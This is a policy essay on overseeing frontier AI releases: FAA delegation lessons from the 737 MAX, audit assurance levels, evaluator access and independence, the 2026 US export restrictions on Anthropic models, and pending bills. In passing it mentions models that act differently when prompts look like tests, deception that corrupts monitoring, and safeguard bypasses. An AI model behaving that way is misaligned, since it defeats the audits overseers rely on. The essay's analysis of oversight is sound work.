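Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, traces the practice to the 1920s, when federal agencies relied on private individuals to help inspect and test aircraft. Under the current system, called Organization Designation Authorization, a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees to do approval work for the FAA. The company pays them, but they are supposed to do this work independently of it. The FAA can overrule them or withdraw the authority.

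The agency delegates because it has too few people. In 2021 its certification service had about 1,350 staff and $260 million a year to oversee some 1,600 manufacturers. The agency was supposed to delegate routine, low-risk work and keep any work that was new or critical to safety.

That division broke down on the 737 MAX. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45 people, 24 of them engineers. Boeing had 1,500 authorised representatives, more than 60 for every engineer in that office.

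Some of these representatives raised safety problems inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. Boeing also withheld the result of a simulator session. MCAS, the software involved in both crashes, switched on by mistake during the session, and Boeing's test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. The pilot called the outcome catastrophic. In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39 percent of the representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure".

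Government employees failed too. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's specialists over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a group of earlier enforcement cases, representatives had been found arguing the company's side. Boeing settled those cases in 2015 for an initial $12 million, about five hours of its 2018 gross profit.

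Delegation doesn't fully explain the crashes. American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when the FAA was already delegating heavily. The committee's staff think this record made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress responded with the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*. It removed an earlier requirement that the FAA "delegate fully" the tasks listed in a company's approved manual, as the copy of the US Code on CustomsMobile shows. The FAA must now approve or reject each employee a company proposes, although an employee may start work conditionally for up to 30 days.

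Elias explains that it is now illegal to put undue pressure on these employees or to give them work unrelated to certification. According to AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*, supervisors who do so face civil penalties, and the FAA must appoint safety advisers to stay in touch with the employees. The act also addresses the silence of Boeing's representatives with a section on disclosing safety-critical information.

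Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers' employees. The agency could hardly have replaced 1,500 Boeing employees with its own. Travel Weekly's *Pilots praise beefed-up FAA aircraft certification* reports that the act restricts delegation for key safety features and allows it for less critical work.

### Which parts of the lesson apply to AI

An aviation representative usually compares a part with a written rule. Frontier AI has few such rules, so most of the important questions about a new model are of the kind the FAA was meant to decide itself. A regulator could let a developer's staff run fixed, automated tests, because its own examiners can rerun a sample. It would be unwise to let the developer's staff decide how hard to attack the safeguards or whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

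The duty to pass on bad news applies directly to AI, so a researcher who finds that a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test should have to tell the regulator as well as a manager. Researchers may need stronger protection from pressure than staff at Boeing, since many AI specialists own shares in the companies and would gain from a successful launch.

The FAA's main reason for delegating, the number of manufacturers it has to oversee, hardly applies to the handful of frontier developers.

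### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors do most of the work under government supervision. Several contributors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit.

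| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The model's answers and written reasoning, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Deliberate concealment; skills that are hard to elicit | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, safety documents, computing records, staff interviews | Secret training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
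| 3, high | Several years | Everything, including weights and training data | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several audit teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost figures very uncertain. They recommend level 1 audits for all frontier developers and, soon, level 2 audits for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought level 3 was at least very difficult and level 4 was infeasible. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. METR saw the unredacted text for that review.

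Level 1 auditors largely rely on what the company tells them. Crucial information about the 737 MAX never left the company, and a level 1 audit would probably miss similar information withheld about an AI model. Level 2 auditors are more likely to find it, because they repeat some of the company's own tests, ask staff how decisions were actually made, and check that the model they examined is the one on sale.

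But a level 2 audit takes months, and Hassabis's plan allows 30 days before a release. A regulator could instead audit each company at level 2 once a year and check each new model more briefly. The paper suggests something similar, with deep reviews of management every six or twelve months, extra reviews after events such as releases, and automated monitoring of daily changes.

### What evaluators need and what they get

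*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. It describes three depths of access to the model.

- **Black-box access** lets evaluators put questions to the model and read its answers. It can include a version without refusal training, which shows whether the model lacks a skill or is only declining to use it.
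- **Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the model's workings and lets evaluators train it further on their own data, which can bring out hidden abilities.
- **White-box access** lets them inspect and change the model's internal states as it works.

Grey-box access can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of beginning its reply with a word that signals it will comply with a dangerous request. An evaluator who sees only replies would need about 3,000 attempts to be 95 percent sure of seeing this at least once. An evaluator with grey-box access, who can read the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, could find it in a single attempt.

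Information matters as much. An evaluator who knows which dangerous topics were in the training data knows where to look, and one with the company's full test reports can spot weak methods. In one case, METR received only OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance is easy for a company to give, and outsiders can't check it.

Most evaluators get black-box access, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design new ones or repeat those that failed. Brundage and colleagues add that developers sometimes change the model during an evaluation, set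 very low limits on the number of questions, or decline to promise that they won't train on the test material.

Access has improved in some cases since January. Transluce, for example, spent six weeks inside OpenAI. But AISI's cyber tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in November lasted four days.

### How many releases could they examine?

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide specialise in independent safety testing of frontier AI. In January 2026 METR had about 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests mainly for deception, had 15 to 20. AISI reported more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. Sexton put CAISI's budget at $15 million in August.

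These figures allow a rough estimate, assuming that each organisation spends half its resources on examining models and half on research and building tests. If people work 46 weeks a year, an organisation with 100 staff has 2,300 person-weeks a year for examining models (100 × 46 ÷ 2). If ten people take six weeks to do a level 1 audit and sixteen weeks to do a level 2 audit, the audits use 60 and 160 person-weeks respectively. For CAISI, the estimate is half the budget divided by the audit costs given above.

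| Examiner | Level 1 audits a year | Or level 2 audits a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | 38 | 14 |
| METR | 8–19 | 3–7 |
| Apollo Research | 6–8 | 2–3 |
| CAISI | 12–25 | 7 at most |

If five developers each released six significant models or updates a year, roughly Anthropic's pace in 2026, examiners would have 30 to cover. CAISI could not give all of them even a level 1 audit. With the $100 million a year that Sexton wants, it could afford level 2 audits for all 30 if it could hire the people. Adding the private evaluators' figures to CAISI's would overstate the total, because a full examination needs specialists in hacking, biology and loss of control, and few private evaluators have all three.

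Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors partly because governments struggle to hire and keep experts. Their own figures weaken this argument, since AISI has more technical staff than METR and Apollo Research have employees. Britain has shown that a government can build a strong team if it pays for one. They also argue that private auditors keep power over AI from collecting in one institution, which is harder to dismiss after the FAA's deference to Boeing.

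### Choosing a lenient evaluator

If developers can choose their evaluator, one that objects to 20% of models will lose clients to an equally skilled one that objects to 5%, even if nobody asks the stricter one to change a finding. An evaluator can also come to depend on a client for other work. Before Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning about $25 million from auditing the company and $27 million from advising it.

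Financial rules often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. An evaluator that worked equally for five frontier developers would get 20 percent of its fees from each and would fail this test unless it had enough other customers.

Random assignment would stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this approach in Gujarat, India, where factories had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The results, published in 2013, are encouraging, but a model evaluation would be harder to recheck than a chimney's smoke, because two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about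 a model. Random assignment also requires interchangeable evaluators, so a regulator would have to draw from a separate pool of specialists for each risk.

Pooled funding would cost developers little. Thirty level 2 audits at $1 million each would come to $30 million, or $6 million for each of five developers. That is 0.6 percent of a $1 billion research budget. But a levy would not make evaluators fully independent unless the law also guaranteed them access to each new model.

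Rating evaluators requires someone to check their work. Brundage and colleagues propose a body that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation, similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American financial auditors. The new body could have a second team repeat an audit with the same access and compare the conclusions. This would be a better basis for a rating than paperwork, since the Oversight Board's inspections keep finding financial auditors who follow checklists mechanically and risk missing larger problems. Simply counting the objections each evaluator raises would be unfair to one that happened to examine safer models, but assigning evaluators to models at random would even this out over time.

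### Evaluators as targets

An evaluator may have a version of the model that answers any question about weapons or hacking, along with a list of ways around the public version's safeguards. If the evaluator is a 20-person non-profit, a criminal or foreign spy might find it easier to break into than the developer. A dishonest employee of the evaluator could also misuse the model.

Developers can give evaluators fairly deep access to a model through an interface while keeping the weights on their own servers, according to Charnock and colleagues. A thief who stole an evaluator's password would not get the weights, and could use the model only until the developer noticed and closed the account. Some risk remains, because researchers have shown that the probabilities a model outputs can reveal details of its design. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, access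 limited to what each person's task requires, and logs of everything evaluators do. For the most sensitive documents, evaluators could visit a supervised reading room.

Assigning evaluators at random is one remedy for leniency, but it makes security harder because it requires a large pool of evaluators, any of whom could have a breach. If each evaluator had an independent 2 percent chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be 2 percent with one evaluator and about 18 percent with ten.

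Having all evaluators work at the developer's offices would reduce this risk, but the developer could then watch the tests and train its next model to pass them. A secure government site would keep the tests private, but the developer would have to trust the government with access to its model. Engineers are working on a way to run the tests on protected hardware without showing the model to the evaluator or the questions to the developer. As of January 2026, Anthropic and AISI had tried this only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

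## How governments have used their powers over releases so far

Officials decide what to do when examiners report that a model is dangerous. They might act too late, block a safe model by mistake, or use the power against a company they dislike. So far they have little track record to judge. Among the main current laws on frontier models, only the EU's lets officials take a model off the market. The US government took one off the market in June 2026 without a law written for that purpose.

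### What the laws require before a release

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers, but none requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of such a developer's yearly revenue.

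New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated the removal of that ban before the law was finalized.

Outside evaluation has been just as hard to get into law. New York and California both considered requiring it and then dropped the idea, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315. None of the three states adopted the most controversial part of California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills failed, while those close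 to what companies already did became law.

The EU's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm. A developer that uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Developers can show they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories agree to give the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each new model, normally by the time it goes on sale. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before sales begin.

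However, Article 93 of the act lets the Commission tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. These powers took effect in August 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have used them against a model yet, so the only real evidence of how a government behaves when it stops a frontier model comes from the United States.

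### The executive order of 2 June

The Trump administration came to office opposed to AI regulation but began to reconsider in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said officials were studying an order under which models would be released "after they've been proven safe".

The order that President Trump signed was much weaker. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", and could work with officials to select those partners.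 An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. According to Just Security, a legal website, the signed version also added a clause saying that it imposed no mandate.

Under that clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises compulsory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The clause limits only what officials may do under that section, so it is not a general promise that the government will not block releases. The order separately preserves every power that other laws give to federal departments, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

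### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026 (Albergotti, 2026, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*). In it, Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check the nationality of millions of users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

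According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds he cited. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

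Neither ground fits the order well. The second concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner. The department had also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department authority over remote access. Mayer Brown reasonably takes this as a sign that the department did not already have that authority.

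The government gave its fullest account a month later. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", as S&P Global (2026) reports. He would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models' safeguards. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was CAISI's job. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences, had not formally reviewed the order, and he said the law did not require them to.

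Kessler's account is plausible but incomplete. Researchers had reportedly found a way to bypass the safeguards and access the models' hacking skills. But a bypass cannot have been the government's only criterion, because AISI has bypassed the safeguards of every system it has examined. The government must have thought this case was worse than the others, but it has not published the evaluation that would show why.

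### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, mostly defenders of critical infrastructure, to use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and a commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. A spokesman told Fortune (2026) that in two weeks the Commerce Department had protected both security and American leadership in AI.

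At the end of the month, Lutnick withdrew the restrictions on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. DW reports that Anthropic had first agreed to several conditions, including proactively looking for security problems and addressing them. Sexton's complaint that the government lifted the restrictions without explanation is therefore a little too strong, but these statements don't make clear what another developer would have to do to have similar restrictions lifted.

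The approved defenders got Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable 5 back, although Mythos 5 has looser safeguards. That order made sense if officials were worried about who could use the hacking capabilities, since they could vet a short list of organisations but not the public. They could have allowed access only to vetted organisations from 12 June. Instead they used a law that restricts access by nationality, and American hospitals and power companies lost the tool for two weeks along with everyone else.

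Members of Congress objected to the order in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, saying it raised important questions for the whole American AI industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Lutnick withdrew the order about a week later, so the courts may never decide whether it was lawful.

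### Voluntary review after June

Two weeks after the restrictions on Anthropic began, OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it limited the 26 June release to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. The government cleared a broad launch on about 8 July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The think tank argues that no company could treat such a request as optional after what happened to Anthropic.

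Kessler's testimony supports that reading. Asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Participation is voluntary under the order of 2 June, but he was in effect warning developers that the bureau might restrict their models if they declined.

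In early August the administration finished the detailed framework the order called for but kept it secret. Conner found in October that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework excludes open models. An American company may therefore have to hold back a model offered through an API while anyone can download a Chinese open model such as Kimi K3.

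In August, ARI said the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases" on unspecified criteria. The public record supports the claim about criteria, since the cyber test is classified and the framework is secret, but it gives less support to "regularly". The two known cases are an order that led Anthropic to withdraw models already on sale and a request that led OpenAI to delay a full launch by about 12 days. Both companies have since released stronger models. There may have been other, undisclosed requests, and this secrecy is itself a problem because nobody can show whether a secret system is harsh or lenient.

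### Whether politics played a part

The Center for American Progress gives reasons to suspect that officials might abuse their power over releases. The Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". The president had also issued an order against "woke AI", so officials might secretly demand changes to a model's political answers before clearing it. They could also give one political party early access to a new model but not the other, or delay a competitor of a company in which the president's family had invested.

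These last examples are hypothetical, and the centre accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The reported flaw, the 18-day limit on the restrictions, and the fact that OpenAI also had to wait, despite having no such quarrel with the government, all count against simple retaliation. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties attached, and no public evidence shows that they were treated differently because of a difference in risk.

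Members of both parties have raised concerns about the method. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Anthropic wants the government to have a power to block models, but wrote on the day of the order that this use of it was not "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". The company had an interest in saying so, but the published documents support its criticism on transparency and clarity.

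### What a statute would change

This power comes from export law, so officials will keep it unless Congress legislates to remove or limit it. The events of June could be seen as a reason to remove it. A clear statute that only limited the power might even make matters worse, because the weak legal basis for the June order gave customers something to challenge in court.

The most detailed attempt to do so is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Under the July text, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve a weapon, a cyberattack or other serious crime without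 meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

| | The order of 12 June | An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | None given for the restrictions | A preliminary basis at once, and a written finding before the order becomes final |
| Who loses access | All foreign nationals | Whichever users, uses or channels the Secretary names |
| Duration | "Until further notice" | Up to 45 days at first, then 90 days at a time |
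| Chance to fix the problem first | Not required | Required, unless the danger is too imminent |
| Congress | Members wrote to ask for an explanation | Receives a copy within three days |
| Courts | A customer sued after 11 days | No review until the order is final, except of constitutional claims against the law itself |

Most of these changes would have helped in June. With them, the Secretary could have restricted the models' hacking functions, or limited those functions to approved defenders, without basing the restriction on nationality. Anthropic could have demanded a hearing and seen the information used to justify the order.

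The provision in the last row is a step backwards. A developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the department would have 30 days from that request to decide. For up to 45 days, no court could suspend the first order on ordinary legal grounds. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, so under this bill they could have begun and ended without a judge examining the evidence. ARI's 72-hour limit protects developers much better, and the bill's longer delay would be harder to defend under *Freedman v. Maryland*.

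The bill would make this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That answers the objection that a new law would just add to the powers officials already have. However, a Secretary who cited some other ground, such as the risk that foreign spies would use a model, could argue that export law still applied. Lutnick relied on almost exactly that ground in June. Congress could close this gap by extending the rule to any restriction based on what a model can do.

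The Secretary would also still make the decision, and would have to consult the bill's new Under Secretary for AI Security but could overrule them. An independent commission, or a requirement that CAISI publish its technical findings, would make it harder to use the power politically. The June record is a good argument for a statute with tight limits, but a weaker one for this bill.

### Routine checks under the FRONTIER Act

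Emergency orders are meant to be rare. For ordinary releases, the bill would require a report on each new model at or before its launch, as California does, and yearly audits of large developers. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need a licensed private verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months and would also cover models used only inside the company. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

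The verifier would judge whether a developer had reduced its risks to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as the level where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This gives verifiers some standard to apply, but two competent verifiers could easily disagree about, for example, how many new medicines would justify a small chance of a mass killing. The bill would not require a model to meet the standard before it went on sale.

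### The other bills in Congress

Members of both chambers of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Four proposals deal most directly with testing or blocking frontier models.

| Proposal | Trigger | Tests | Power to block | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal, September 2025 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Compulsory evaluation programme at the Energy Department | No release for developers that do not take part | No override |
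| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Leading developers | Audits twice a year | None reported | Three-year freeze on state laws about AI development |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties for larger companies | Yearly audits; licensed verifiers for the largest | Emergency orders by the Commerce Secretary | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports; spares child-safety laws |
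| Senate draft, September 2026 | Most advanced capabilities | In dispute | Yes, with a challenge in federal court | Overrides state AI laws |

The bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closest to aircraft approval, because a developer would have to submit its model to the government before releasing it. But a developer that took part could release its model even if the results were poor. Congress would decide the form of a permanent system later, which is reasonable because there is no accepted test yet.

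Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws for three years and write existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Some people who would otherwise favour federal rules don't support such bills because they would lose existing state protections.

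John Thune, the Republican majority leader, drafted the Senate bill with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the draft. It would legally require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have or who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so the draft's limits on government power cannot yet be compared with those in the FRONTIER Act.

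Congress has moved slowly. In June, a House committee approved Obernolte's separate bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committees by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor. One reason is that President Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act followed in November.

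None of the four proposals had become law by early December 2026. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. For now, the secret framework and the export laws remain the federal government's main ways to control a release.

### Britain's missing powers

Britain's AISI is experienced at testing frontier models, but it does so by agreement with their developers and cannot order a company to hand over a model or withhold one from release. In *Guardrails for growth*, published in November, a committee of MPs listed "irreversible release" among the gaps in British rules. Ministers could still negotiate with a company that sells access to a model, but a power to stop the release of open weights would be useful only if Parliament created it before the release.
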